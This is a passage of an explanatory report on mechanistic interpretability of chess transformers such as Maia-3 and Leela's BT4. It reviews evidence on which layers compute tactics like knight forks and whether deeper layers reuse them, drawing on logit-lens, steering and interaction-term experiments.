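# Where transformer networks compute tactical features and whether later layers reuse them

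## How a chess transformer turns a board into a move

A chess transformer is a neural network that takes in a chess position and scores every possible move. It does this in one pass through a stack of layers, without trying out any moves. In older chess engines, programmers wrote the rules for judging a position by hand, and the engine handled tactics by searching through replies and counter-replies. The transformer instead learned from a very large number of positions, so researchers have to examine the computations inside the trained network to find out how it handles a tactic. This kind of research is called mechanistic interpretability.

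Take a position from Litman's *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork?* (2026). Black is to move and has a knight on e4. White's queen stands on d3 and White's king on h1. The knight jumps to f2, and from there it attacks both of them. A move by which one piece attacks two valuable pieces at once is a fork, and a fork of king and queen is a royal fork. It normally wins the queen, because White has to deal with the attack on the king first and Black then takes the queen. (Here the move happens to be checkmate too, which Litman notes as a confound: a black bishop on h2 takes away the king's last squares. Without that bishop the king would step to g1 and the knight would capture on d3, as in an ordinary fork.)

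A strong network gives the knight move to f2 a high score, so somewhere between input and output it has to detect that a knight on f2 would attack both d3 and h1. At which layer does that happen? Do later layers use the result in further computation, or simply pass it on to the output?

### What happens inside a layer

Most of these networks represent the board as 64 tokens, one per square. A token is one item of a transformer's input; in a language model, it is a word or part of a word. Each square has its own vector, a list of numbers that the layers update in turn, which researchers call the residual stream. At the start, the vector for d3 encodes a white queen, and the vector for f2 encodes little more than an empty square.

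A layer consists of an attention sublayer followed by an MLP sublayer (the letters stand for multilayer perceptron). Each of them reads the vectors, computes something and adds the result back in. For square *i*, and leaving aside the steps that rescale the vectors:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{Attention}_i(x_1,\dots,x_{64}), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{MLP}(x_i)$$

Each sublayer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so information from layer 1 can still be present at layer 6. Later layers can therefore reuse it, but the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

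The two formulas differ in their inputs. The MLP works on one square's vector at a time, while attention has all 64 to draw on. It does so through several heads that run side by side, each with its own learned matrices $W^Q$, $W^K$ and $W^V$. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, write the standard form like this, with $d$ for the length of the vectors:

$$e_{ij} = \frac{(x_i W^Q)(x_j W^K)^T}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(x_j W^V)$$

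The score $e_{ij}$ measures how relevant square *j* is to square *i*. The middle formula turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, which the head uses to mix information from the other squares into square *i*.

The MLP at f2 receives only the vector for f2. If that vector encodes only an empty square, the MLP cannot detect a queen on d3 or a king on h1. A fork is a relation between the landing square and two other squares, so detecting one requires attention, the only part of the network that moves information between squares.

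In principle, a single layer could detect the fork. The squares e4, d3 and h1 all lie a knight's move away from f2, so one head that attends along knight moves could bring information about Black's knight, the queen and the king to f2, and the MLP of the same layer could respond to the combination. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, inspected the 360 heads of one network by eye and found 22 whose attention follows knight moves, spread fairly evenly over its layers. The architecture therefore allows a fork signal in layer 0, but whether a trained network computes one there has to be tested.

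Chess networks also have a component that ordinary transformers lack, called geometric attention bias. In text, closeness is a decent guide to relevance, but on a chessboard h8 may matter more than a2 to a bishop on a1. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) therefore compresses the whole board into a summary, uses it to generate a bias for every pair of squares in every head, and adds that bias to $e_{ij}$. The bias only changes how strongly one square attends to another, so it acts through the attention sublayer.

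In Litman's position, both terms contribute to the attention scores of head 5 of layer 5 (L5H5) in a small network of this design. With f2 as the attending square, the geometric bias is 3.05 towards the queen on d3 and 3.39 towards the king on h1, while the ordinary content term adds only 0.62 and 1.45. Most of each score therefore comes from the geometry of the knight's move. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the total scores, so the king's square gets about three times the weight of the queen's. These numbers show where the head attends, but they do not yet establish that the fork's score depends on that attention.

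### From 64 vectors to one move

After the last layer, a final stage called the policy head turns the vectors into scores for moves. It identifies a move by the square a piece leaves and the square where it lands. In the design of Monroe and colleagues, one learned matrix turns each square's vector into a "from" vector, another turns it into a "to" vector, and the score of a move from *s* to *t* is their scaled product:

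$$\text{logit}(s \to t) = \frac{(x_s W^{\text{from}})(x_t W^{\text{to}})^T}{\sqrt{d}}$$

The network gives each move a logit, a raw score, and a last step converts the scores of all the moves into probabilities. The output covers 4352 moves, made up of 64 × 64 = 4096 pairs of starting and destination squares and another 256 entries for pawn promotions. Most of these moves are illegal in any given position.

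Under this formula, the score of the knight's fork from e4 to f2 depends only on the final vectors of those two squares, not on those of d3 and h1, where the queen and king stand. Information about the two targets can therefore affect the score only if it reaches e4 or f2 by the last attention sublayer. The architecture sets a latest possible point for this as well as an earliest one, with the entire stack between them.

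The network could also choose a knight fork without computing a signal for the fork itself. A move's score is the sum of many contributions. One component could raise it because the knight gives check, and another because the knight attacks the queen. The move could then get the highest score even though nothing inside the network represents both threats in combination.

### Three networks

Most of the direct evidence on forks comes from Maia-3, which Monroe and colleagues built to predict human players' moves. It has versions with 5, 23 and 79 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), all with 8 layers. The training data are fast games played on the online platform Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025, and the network learns to predict each move and the result of the game. On the standard test set, the largest version correctly predicts the human move 57.1% of the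 time, and the smallest does so 55.4% of the time.

Maia-3 also takes the ratings of both players as input, on the Elo scale that chess uses for playing strength. The network blends two learned vectors, one for a very weak player and one for a very strong one. For a rating *k*:

$$e_k = \gamma\, e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\, e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

The mix is 70% weak and 30% strong at a rating of 1500, and half and half at 2500. A researcher can change the rating without changing any learned weights, and so test whether where a computation happens in the network depends on skill.

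Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that combines a network with a tree search, which follows up promising moves and spends more visits on those that turn out well. Interpretability researchers mostly switch the search off and study the network alone. The network still plays well without it. Jenner and colleagues report that a Lichess bot running a slightly smaller Leela network without search has reached ratings above 2600. The version they studied has 15 layers with 24 heads each and vectors of 768 numbers. They put its size at 109 million parameters, as does *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025). Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, give about 95 million for the same network, but the difference doesn't affect conclusions about depth.

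Leela's policy head is trained on games that the engine played against itself. For each position, it learns to reproduce the share of visits that the search gave to each move. In effect, the network has to produce in one pass what the search found by following many continuations. Leela's original input also includes the seven preceding positions of the game. Jenner and colleagues retrained the network slightly so that it could do without them, while Sandmann and colleagues mostly kept the original.

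The third network, which has 270 million parameters, was trained by Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues in 2024 to play at grandmaster strength without search. It learned by imitating the evaluations of a much stronger chess program. Its input is a line of text in Forsyth–Edwards notation, the standard notation for chess positions, which is converted into 77 tokens, 64 for the squares and 13 for other facts about the position. Monroe and colleagues point out that its position encoding treats the squares as points on a single line, so opposite corners of the board count as maximally far apart even though they share a diagonal. In the form they tested, the network evaluates the legal moves one at a time and picks the one with the best expected result. Because no single pass scores all the moves, an experiment that follows the score of e4–f2 through the layers can't be applied to this network without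 changes.

Results from one of these networks need not hold in another. Layer 5 is the sixth of eight layers in Maia-3 and the sixth of fifteen in Leela, so it is late in Maia-3 but fairly early in Leela. The networks' training also differs. Training doesn't reward Leela for overlooking a fork that the search found, while Maia-3 at a low rating has to assign probability to the moves of players who miss it. Head labels also don't carry over between versions of Maia-3. Litman's first experiments use the 5-million-parameter version, which has 8 heads per layer, and his later paper, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (Litman, 2026), uses the 23-million-parameter version, which has 16, so L5H5 refers to a different head in each.

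### The tools

Some methods only read what is inside the network. The logit lens sends the residual stream from an intermediate layer directly to the policy head, skipping the later layers. This shows how the network would rank the moves if the pass stopped there, but it cannot detect anything written in a form that the policy head does not read. Litman applies the lens to Maia-3 at 18 points: at the input, after each of the 16 sublayers, and at the final output. Leela rescales the residual stream itself after every sublayer, so Sandmann and colleagues adapt the method by setting the output of every later sublayer to zero and keeping the rescaling.

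A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a layer's activations, for instance whether f2 is a forking square from f2's vector alone. If the probe is accurate, the layer contains that information in a form a simple classifier can extract, but the network itself may not extract it.

A transcoder is a substitute for an MLP, trained to produce the same output from the same input with only a few of its units active at a time. It shows which separate signals the MLP computes, because a unit that is mostly inactive is easier to interpret than a neuron that responds to many different inputs.

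The other methods interfere with the forward pass. Ablation removes the output of one component and runs the rest of the network as usual, to test whether the network needs that component for a given move. The component can be as large as a whole layer or as small as one of Leela's roughly 1.5 million attention weights.

Activation patching runs the network on the original position and on an altered copy (say, with White's queen moved from d3 to a square that the knight on f2 would not attack), then copies an activation from the altered run into the original run. If the fork's score drops sharply, that activation carried the difference between the two positions, so the method locates the decisive information at a given depth. The choice of alteration matters, so Jenner and colleagues tried hundreds of small changes per position. They kept those that ruined the best move in Leela's evaluation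 but hardly affected a tiny network of 390,000 parameters, which screened out changes that any crude rule of thumb would catch.

### Four meanings of "where"

Two researchers can both be right when they report that a network computes a fork in different layers, because they may have identified different events in the computation.

The fork becomes decodable at the layer from which a probe can detect it. It becomes visible to the policy head when the logit lens shows the forking move with a high score. The fork can become decodable many layers before it becomes visible. It cannot become decodable later if the probe has the same form as the policy head, because such a probe could copy the policy head's weights. Litman's posts use "decodable" differently, for a move that scores highly under the logit lens, which this report calls visible to the policy head.

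The fork signal also becomes causally necessary, so that damaging it lowers the move's score. Disturbing the d3 vector at the very start damages the fork signal too, but only because it corrupts the information about the queen. Jenner and colleagues see something similar in Leela, where patching in the early layers has the largest effect on the square they altered. To find when the fork signal itself becomes necessary, an experiment has to disturb the combination of the two attacks while leaving each attack intact.

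Last, a later component may read the signal and compute something new from it, such as whether the line still works after White's best reply. Probes, the logit lens and ordinary ablation cannot detect this. Ablation lowers the score in the same way whether the signal went straight to the policy head or through three more layers of processing. To detect the later computation, an experimenter has to cut the connection between the component that writes the signal and the one suspected of reading it, then check whether the second component's output changes.

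Researchers have three accounts of what such experiments should find. In the early-reuse account, the network computes tactical features in its shallow layers, and deeper layers use them in further computation. In the late-computation account, those features form only in the deep layers, shortly before the output. In the distributed account, the network builds a tactic such as a fork over many layers from simpler signals, such as a check and an attack on the queen, and no single place in the network represents the fork itself.

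## The case that tactics are computed early and reused

A layer can only use features that earlier layers have computed. Leela has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, so twelve later layers could use a fork signal computed in layer 2, but only one could use a signal computed in layer 13.

The difference matters because a fork rarely settles a position. A black knight on f2 might fork king and queen, but a white rook on f1 can capture it. Or the knight might win the queen but no longer be in place to stop White from giving mate. To account for such replies, the network has to compute what follows from the fork. Each step that depends on the one before needs at least one further sublayer, and the network makes only one pass, so the later it computes the fork, the fewer of these steps it can complete.

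Tom Griffiths, a professor at Princeton University, predicted from this that a more skilled network should learn to compute features such as forks earlier, so that it can reuse them in later layers. Litman reports the prediction as a personal communication from September 2026. (Litman's own measurements on Maia-3 suggest the opposite, although they vary the rating input of one trained network and do not compare networks of different strength.) Training rewards good moves, so it would favour an early signal only because later layers can use it to produce better moves.

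Leela is a better place to look for this than Maia-3, because Leela is trained to match a search, and any layers that approximate working through the replies to a fork would help it do that.

The argument holds only if later layers use the fork signal for more than passing it on to the policy head. If a fork only raises the score of the forking move, the last layer can do that as well as the third. Even the rook on f1 doesn't show that the fork must be computed early, because the network could compute "White covers f2" and "a knight on f2 attacks king and queen" separately and combine them only at the end. Having more layers left after the fork is computed helps only with steps that need the fork as an input. Early computation also has a drawback, since the signal takes up part of a square's vector until a later layer reads it.

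The other assumption is that shallow layers can compute a fork. They at least have access to the geometry. Monroe and colleagues measured how much the two parts of Maia-3's attention scores, a geometric bias and an ordinary content term, vary over 30,000 positions. For a given square and head, the bias is similar from one position to the next (an average correlation of 0.770), while the content term is much less so (0.230). Between different squares of the same position, the bias is nearly uncorrelated (0.005) and the content term is highly correlated (0.816). The bias is therefore a fairly stable map of which squares are related to which, and a head can use it in layer 0, before other layers have computed anything.

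Monroe and colleagues also trained a transcoder on layers 3 and 4 of Maia-3's eight layers, and report that many of its 8,192 units respond to tactical patterns such as forks and pins. Of the units they describe individually, one in layer 3 is active on squares from which a knight can give check, and another on a king in danger of mate on the back rank. One in layer 4 is active on an enemy knight pinned by a bishop. Maia-3 therefore has tactical signals by the middle of the stack, with three or four layers remaining. Monroe and colleagues chose those two layers because early trials found the most interpretable units there, so the result doesn't show whether the signals first appear in layer 1 or in layer 3, or whether a later layer uses them.

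### Replacing the sublayers of BT4

Testing whether later layers use an early result requires changing that result and observing the effect on them. Lin, Jin and colleagues did this with a Leela network called BT4 in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026). BT4 has 15 layers, like the Leela network in Jenner and colleagues' experiments, but is wider, with 32 heads per layer and vectors of 1024 numbers. Without search, it solved 99.6% of a set of mate-in-one puzzles and 70.7% of a set of mate-in-five puzzles.

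Lin and colleagues trained a substitute for every sublayer. For the MLPs, they used transcoders with 16,384 units per layer, but only the 30 most active units can contribute on each square. Each of these adds a fixed direction to the square's vector, scaled by the unit's activation.

Attention needed a different tool because, as He, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, an attention head often does several unrelated jobs, and several heads may share one job. They call this attention superposition. To address it, they replace the heads of a layer with thousands of much narrower attention units, few of which are active at a time. In a small language model, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads in each layer, and about a quarter of the units corresponded to work that the original network had spread over several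 heads.

Such a unit still computes attention weights in the usual way, but it moves only a single number. With $A_{ij}$ for the attention from square *i* to square *j* and $v_j$ for the number the unit extracts at *j*, its activation on square *i* is

$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Each term of the sum is the contribution of one square, so a researcher can see which squares the activation came from. If a unit is active on h7 and nearly the whole sum comes from d3, where there is a bishop, the unit is probably carrying information about that bishop to h7. Lin and colleagues used 16,384 of these units for each attention sublayer of BT4, again with 30 active per square.

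The substitutes account for more than 60% of the variance in the output of every sublayer, but attention in the middle layers is harder to reproduce than the rest. These errors limit what Lin and colleagues can find. They matter less for the interventions, which run the original network and use the units only to choose which direction to change.

Three chess players, the strongest rated above 2100, scored units from 1 to 5 on how consistently each responds to one recognisable thing. Transcoder units averaged 4.15, attention units 3.73, and ordinary MLP neurons 2.05.

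### What the units respond to at each depth

Lin and colleagues also wrote explicit rules for selected units and compared them with the units' activations. Precision is the share of a unit's active squares that satisfy the rule. Recall is the share of rule-satisfying squares on which the unit is active. "Own" below refers to the side to move.

| Layer | Sublayer | What the unit responds to | Precision | Recall |
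|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | MLP | An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| 0 | Attention | Squares an opposing rook covers along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| 1 | Attention | Squares beside the opposing king where the own queen can give check | 83.5% | 33.1% |
| 1 | MLP | Squares where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | MLP | Loss of the own rook or queen after a check (tested as a skewer) | 71.5% | 11.6% |
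| 5 | Attention | Squares the own knight can reach | 100% | 61.3% |
| 6 | MLP | An opposing piece that an own pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| 8 | Attention | A check threatened by an opposing rook or queen within two moves | 98.3% | 39.5% |
| 13 | MLP | Squares where the own queen or rook can give check or mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| 13 | MLP | An opposing pawn whose capture gives check or attacks the queen | 74.0% | 7.7% |
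| 14 | MLP | The destination of the network's preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The mating threats in layer 1 are the most useful entry for the early-reuse account, because a threat of mate in one involves more than piece geometry and BT4 has a signal for it with thirteen layers to go. The signal is rough, since a third of the unit's activations fall outside the rule. The unit's recall is only 10%, but the layer as a whole may detect far more mating threats than one unit does, because several units often cover different varieties of a pattern that the rule treats as one.

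The table doesn't show which layer first computes each concept, though. Lin and colleagues chose these units as examples from hundreds of thousands, and a concept may well appear in an earlier layer than the one where they found a good example. The unit for knight moves is in layer 5, but it would be strange if the network first computed where its knights can go that late.

The skewer in layer 3 comes closest to a royal fork. In a skewer, a piece gives check along a line, the king has to move away, and the attacker captures the rook or queen behind it. As in a fork, one move creates a check and a second attack, and the defender can deal with only one. Lin and colleagues describe the unit as one for losing a rook or queen because of a check, which would include royal forks, but their rule covers only skewers. Some of the 28.5% of activations outside the rule might be forks, or they might be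 noise.

### Making a rook appear to guard h7

The units allow a form of intervention called steering. At some layer, the experimenter takes a unit with activation $a$ and direction $W$ and changes the square's vector $h$ to

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, a\, W$$

With $\alpha = -1$ this removes what the unit contributed. The rest of the pass then runs as normal, and one can measure the change in a move's probability, or the change in some later unit's activation as a fraction of its original value:

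$$\text{Eff}(f \to m) = P(m)\big|_{\tilde{h}} - P(m)\big|_{h}, \qquad \text{Eff}(f_i \to f_j) = \frac{a_j\big|_{\tilde{h}} - a_j\big|_{h}}{a_j\big|_{h}}$$

Supporting the early-reuse account requires the second measure, which shows whether a later unit responds to the signal. The move's score alone can't show this. Lin and colleagues keep the units with the greatest influence on a move, connect those that affect each other, and call the resulting graph a reasoning pathway.

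The main example is a position in which White has mate in one. The queen on h3 captures the pawn on h7 (Qxh7+), protected by the bishop on d3, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 gives Qxh7+ only 28.75% and ranks it below a pawn capture on g7, at 35.8%, with a queen capture on d7 at 26.1%. The network solves nearly all mates in one, so this position is an unusual one to generalise from.

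The layer-0 unit for rook coverage is active on g7, where the rook protects the knight, and inactive on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation from g7 to h7, as though the rook guarded the pawn too. They then looked at units further on:

| Layer | Sublayer | Unit on h7 | Change in activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention | A knight blocks the rook's protection | −100% |
| 1 | Attention | Queen check near the king, supported along a diagonal | −100% |
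| 1 | Attention | Balance of attackers and defenders around the king's pawns | −100% |
| 8 | MLP | Target square for the queen | −100% |
| 13 | MLP | Capture of a pawn that gives check | −14.8% |
| 13 | MLP | Square for a mating queen move | −31.5% |

The probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 9.32%, as it should, because a rook that really guarded h7 could capture the queen.

This is good evidence for reuse. Only the layer-0 MLP lies between the rook-coverage signal and the layer-1 units, so the network uses the signal almost as soon as it is computed. One of the affected units represents a knight interrupting rook coverage, a relation that can't be defined without that coverage. The effects then reach layer 13, which has units for mating squares. However, the reused signal is a rook's range, which is an ingredient of many tactics but not itself a tactic. The queen check in layer 1 is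 closer to being a tactic.

A drop of 100% can overstate how much a signal weakened. Only the 30 most active units on a square count, so a unit that slips to thirty-first place goes to zero even if its underlying signal has weakened only slightly. One of the partial drops in layer 13 was in the unit for a mating queen move, which kept more than two thirds of its activation and so must have had other inputs besides the rook's reach.

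Rook coverage may not have been responsible, since any disturbance of h7 might have had much the same effect. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* raises this problem for Ruoss and colleagues' 270-million-parameter network. Changing activations along a direction for absolute pins (in which a piece may not move because it would expose its king) changed the network's evaluation, but two controls, one of them a placebo direction for a broader concept, weakened the case that pin information was responsible. The equivalent control at h7 would be to copy in an unrelated layer-0 activation of the same size. The affected units all concern attack and defence on h7, which makes a mere disturbance less likely but doesn't rule it out.

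### One bishop, three layers

White's mate also depends on the bishop on d3, which controls h7. Lin and colleagues found three attention units, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about this control from d3 to h7. Their output directions are very similar, with cosine similarities between 0.82 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random pairs average 0.17.

Removing any one of the three units had only a weak effect on the move. When Lin and colleagues blocked the attention from d3 to h7 in all three, the probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.75% to 23.35%. That drop is surprisingly small, because without the bishop's protection the king could take the queen and the move would be a blunder. Either BT4 also carries the information by other routes, or later layers compensate for the loss. Lin and colleagues describe the three units as a case of cross-layer superposition, in which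 a network spreads one function over several layers.

Doubling the steering strength on the three units, to $\alpha = -2$, reduced the probability to 0.7%. This drop may not reflect the true importance of the bishop's control, because a factor of −2 removes the signal and then adds the same amount in the opposite direction, which the units would not normally write. The later layers may be responding to a vector unlike anything in training.

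Lin and colleagues partly answer this. In 100 random positions, they varied $\alpha$ between −2 and 2 for ten units each, and the probability of the top move changed almost linearly, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. But the bishop units don't seem to respond linearly. If blocking them lowers the probability of Qxh7+ by 5.4 percentage points, doubling the strength should lower it by about 11, to around 18%, but it fell to 0.7%. The two interventions aren't quite the same, because blocking removes only the contribution from d3, while steering acts on the whole unit. Still, the gap is too large to give the double-strength result much weight.

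The redundancy doesn't fit well with a simple version of early reuse. If the network computes in layer 1 that the bishop controls h7, and later layers can read the result, they shouldn't need to transfer the same information from d3 again in layers 7 and 8. The vector at d3 may have changed by then, so that the later units transfer something richer, such as that the bishop is supporting an attack. Or the network may not rely on early results surviving, and may instead recompute information close to the layers that use it. The high similarity of the directions, particularly between layers 7 and 8, fits the second explanation a little better.

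White's own pawn on g2 gives a cleaner test. If that pawn is removed from the board, BT4 finds the mate with a probability of 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place but removing the layer-0 unit that detects it gives almost the same probability, 90.6%. This comparison between an intervention on a unit and a real change of position is the paper's best check on steering.

The explanation of why the pawn matters is much weaker. Removing the pawn unit reduces a layer-10 unit for queen exchanges by 37%, and that unit tends to be more active when the queen has protection. It also moves the activation of a layer-8 unit for threatened checks from g2 to g7. Lin and colleagues conclude that the pawn makes White's defences look sound, and so biases BT4 towards a cautious move. But steering the queen-exchange unit directly, even at double strength, adds only 3.62 points to Qxh7+, compared with roughly 62 from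 removing the pawn unit. Copying the layer-8 activation to g7 takes 3.2 points off the pawn capture, compared with about 35 from removing the pawn unit. So an early signal has a very large effect on the move through later layers, but these two later units account for only a small part of it.

### Separate pathways for separate moves

The layers that remain after a feature is computed could help a network by allowing long chains, in which each result feeds the next, and by allowing sharing, in which many later computations use one early result. Lin and colleagues' statistics over many positions bear on both.

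For sharing, they took the 100 most influential units for each of the network's two preferred moves and computed the path overlap, the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either:

$$O = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

The average overlap was 7.05%, or about 13 shared units out of each 100, compared with 0.17% for random sets. In "confident" positions, where the best move led the second by at least 80 percentage points, the overlap was only 1.63%. It rose to 13.7% when both moves started from the same square. Two candidate moves in BT4 therefore rely on largely separate units. One would expect more overlap if the network computed a few tactical facts early and used them for every move, though different facts can matter for unrelated moves. In most of the examples, a unit also belongs to a particular square, and a fork on f2 has little bearing on a pawn move on the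 other side of the board.

The evidence on chains is more favourable. Path cohesion is the average effect that removing an earlier unit has on a later unit in the same move's pathway. Path coupling is the same average for pairs of units from two different moves' pathways. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Later units therefore depend heavily on earlier ones in the same pathway, and this pattern is not limited to the mate on h7.

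I would not lean on the exact size of 67.1%.

The measure divides by the later unit's original activation, so weakly active units can produce very large percentages. It also counts a unit that drops out of the top 30 as a complete loss. The contrast with coupling is more reliable because both figures share these flaws.

The influential units also move across the board as the layers go by. Lin and colleagues added up the effects of all units on each square, for 1,000 random positions, and computed the share belonging to the two squares of the preferred move:

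$$\text{MCR} = \frac{W_{\text{source}} + W_{\text{target}}}{\sum_p W_p}$$

This share, the move-square contribution ratio, rises with depth and is close to 1 by layer 14. That end point is expected, since BT4's policy head scores a move from those two squares alone. The gradual rise is more informative because it shows that much of the information that decides a move is still on other squares in the earlier layers, and that the network moves it to those two squares over many layers rather than in one final step. For a fork on f2, this would mean that information about the queen and king can keep arriving at f2 until quite late in the network.

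### From threats to whole tactics

Four further positions in Lin and colleagues' paper show a similar division of labour between early and late layers, although the paper presents these pathways without the copying and blocking tests used for the main example. In one position, a layer-1 unit detects that the opposing queen threatens mate, and the network chooses a queen check on c4 that also stops the threat. In another, early units detect that queen and rook together threaten mate on h7. An attention unit in layer 13 then carries to h7 the information that a knight can defend it, and one in layer 14 carries this information to the square where the knight has to land. The network detects the threat early and forms its reply in the late layers, as one would expect if those layers were using the earlier information about the threat.

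In one mate in two, White sacrifices a knight on g6 so that a rook can give mate on h4. Units for a rook attack are active on h4 while the network is still choosing the first move, and an attention unit in layer 14 brings that information to g6. Jenner and colleagues had found a head with the same function, L12H12, in their narrower Leela network. It moves information from the target square of a future move to that of the current move. In both networks, an intermediate result about a later move feeds into the choice of the current one, but the transfer takes place in the last three layers.

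None of these examples traces a fork through the network. The skewer unit in layer 3 would be the natural candidate for a whole tactic that later layers reuse, but the mate on h7 doesn't involve it, and its precision and recall don't show which later layers use its output.

In Maia-3, the most likely example of early reuse is a head in layer 2, L2H8. Litman found that ablating it changes the logit of a forking move by roughly 0.5 to 0.75 at every rating he tried, whether the forking piece is a pawn, bishop, knight or rook. The head attends to valuable pieces that stand near each other on diagonals. He suggests that it may compute a reusable primitive, perhaps the location of the pieces worth forking, for deeper heads that specialise in particular attackers. The ablations fit this idea, but they would give the same results if L2H8 contributed to the score on its own and the deeper heads never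 used its output. Even if he is right, L2H8 computes only the targets, and later layers still have to combine them with the knight's move to f2.

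## The case that a fork is assembled from simpler threats

In the distributed account, Maia-3 plays the knight to f2 because the check and the attack on the queen each separately raise the move's score. If that is right, no layer, early or late, computes the fork itself, and researchers can only look for the depth at which the network computes each threat.

The simplest version of this idea is that the logit of a forking move roughly equals the sum of the logits for the two individual threats. David Litman states it in a comment on his chess software, based on his three-part study of the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, which he published on the online forum LessWrong in July and August 2026. The posts were not peer reviewed, and he describes the project as his first experiment in mechanistic interpretability. He revised his interpretation after nearly every control, so the order of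 the experiments matters.

The account makes two claims. The first is that a fork is the sum of simpler threats, with nothing extra for the combination, and the second is that the network adds these threats over many layers. The first could hold without the second, because a network could add the two threats in a single attention head, which would give the fork a fairly definite location. Litman's results support the first claim better than the second.

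### Five hundred forks under the logit lens

Litman collected 500 royal knight forks from Lichess games. In each, the knight lands on an empty square where the opponent can't immediately capture it. He set the network's rating input to 2700, applied the logit lens at all 18 points, and recorded the first point at which the forking move's logit rose above 2.5.

Litman found that that point came directly after the attention sublayer of layer 5 in about 92% of the positions. A jump after an attention sublayer makes sense for a relation between squares. Because only two layers remained, the result looked at this stage like evidence for late computation.

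A few forks crossed the threshold much earlier, some after the attention of layer 1. In one such position, a pawn, a bishop and a rook all protect the landing square, and Litman suspects that early layers raise a move's score if it lands on a safe square. If he is right, a fork's score depends on at least one factor besides the two threats, and the network adds that factor several layers before them.

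A fork that wins the queen is nearly always the best move, so layer 5 might be where the network selects its best move. To test this, Litman tracked the second-best move. Only about 18% of these moves first crossed the threshold after layer 5's attention, and the rest were spread across other depths. This is evidence against layer 5 picking out good moves in general. But second-best moves can involve any piece, so if layer 5 dealt mainly with knights, most second-best moves would cross the threshold at other depths anyway.

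Litman calls the threshold of 2.5 somewhat arbitrary, and the choice affects this comparison in particular. A second-best move usually ends with a lower logit than the best one, so its logit reaches a fixed threshold later in its rise, or never. In his later work on the 23-million-parameter version, Litman uses 75% of each move's own final logit, which is fairer to weak moves. The sample also leans towards easy forks, because he took them from games where the player found the fork.

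### Removing the queen and moving the king

The next experiment separates the two threats by editing the board. Litman deleted the enemy queen and kept the knight move to get a check without a fork. He couldn't delete the king, so he moved the king to another square to get an attack on the queen alone. The new position had to be legal, the king had to be unable to defend the landing square, and the knight's move had to avoid giving check, even by uncovering an attack from another piece. Making both edits leaves a knight move with neither threat.

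| Board | Check | Attack on the queen | Moves first crossing after layer 5's attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fork | Yes | Yes | about 92% |
| Queen deleted | Yes | No | about 70% |
| King moved | No | Yes | about 32% |
| Both edits | No | No | about 6% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from the check. When the knight attacks only the queen, another 29% or so of the moves cross after layer 6's attention, nearly as many as after layer 5. This is the study's best sign that the parts of a fork can appear at different depths, although the two depths are only one layer apart.

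The check-only result at first dismayed Litman, since it suggested that layer 5 had little to do with forks. He then found that the check was still the network's preferred move in only 172 of the 500 positions, or 34%. He reasoned that if layer 5 were just the place where the top move becomes visible, about 34% of the checks should cross there, but 70% did. He concluded that the layer probably handles forcing moves, which demand an immediate reply, and that a fork is the clearest example of one. This inference is a little too quick, because a move can have a logit above 2.5 without being the top move. Some of the checks are also checkmate, since the knight on f2 gives mate whether or not White has a queen.

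The four percentages are almost additive (92 − 70 − 32 + 6 = −4), but this is very weak evidence that the effects of the threats add up. Each percentage counts the moves that exceed a fixed threshold, so a further threat adds nothing to the count if the move is already well above it. A test of additivity has to use the logits themselves.

### The interaction term

Write $\ell$ for the logit of the knight's move at some depth, read through the policy head. Litman combines the four boards into one number:

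$$I = \ell_{\text{fork}} - \ell_{\text{check}} - \ell_{\text{queen}} + \ell_{\text{neither}}$$

The last term is needed because every knight move has some score before any threat comes into it. The check-only and queen-only boards both include this baseline, so subtracting both removes it twice, and adding the "neither" board puts it back once. (The short version, in which the fork equals the sum of two threats, is exact only if the baseline is zero.) Here is an example with invented numbers:

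| Board | Logit if the threats just add | Logit with a bonus for the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Neither threat | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Check only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Queen attack only | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Fork | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **1.5** |

The check adds 2.5 to the baseline of 0.5, and the attack on the queen adds 1.0. If nothing in the network responds to the combination, the fork scores 0.5 + 2.5 + 1.0 = 4.0 and the interaction is zero. A positive interaction is the extra score the fork gets from having both threats at once.

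Litman expected a positive interaction because trained networks tend to give rare but important features their own direction, and a fork that wins the queen is both rare and important. Instead, the interaction stayed near zero through most of the network, including layer 5, where the fork's logit jumps. It rose to about 1.5 only at the very end.

He treats those 1.5 logits as small and possibly not significant, though he allows that a dedicated fork feature might exist there. They aren't small in terms of probability, because a gain of 1.5 logits multiplies a move's odds against any other move by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5. But a positive interaction could arise without a fork signal. Layer 7 further raises the logits of most strong moves. If it raises the leading move's logit by an extra amount, the fork gains more than a check does, because the fork nearly always leads and the check leads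 in only a third of the positions. The interaction would then be positive even though layer 7 responds to a move's rank and not to forks.

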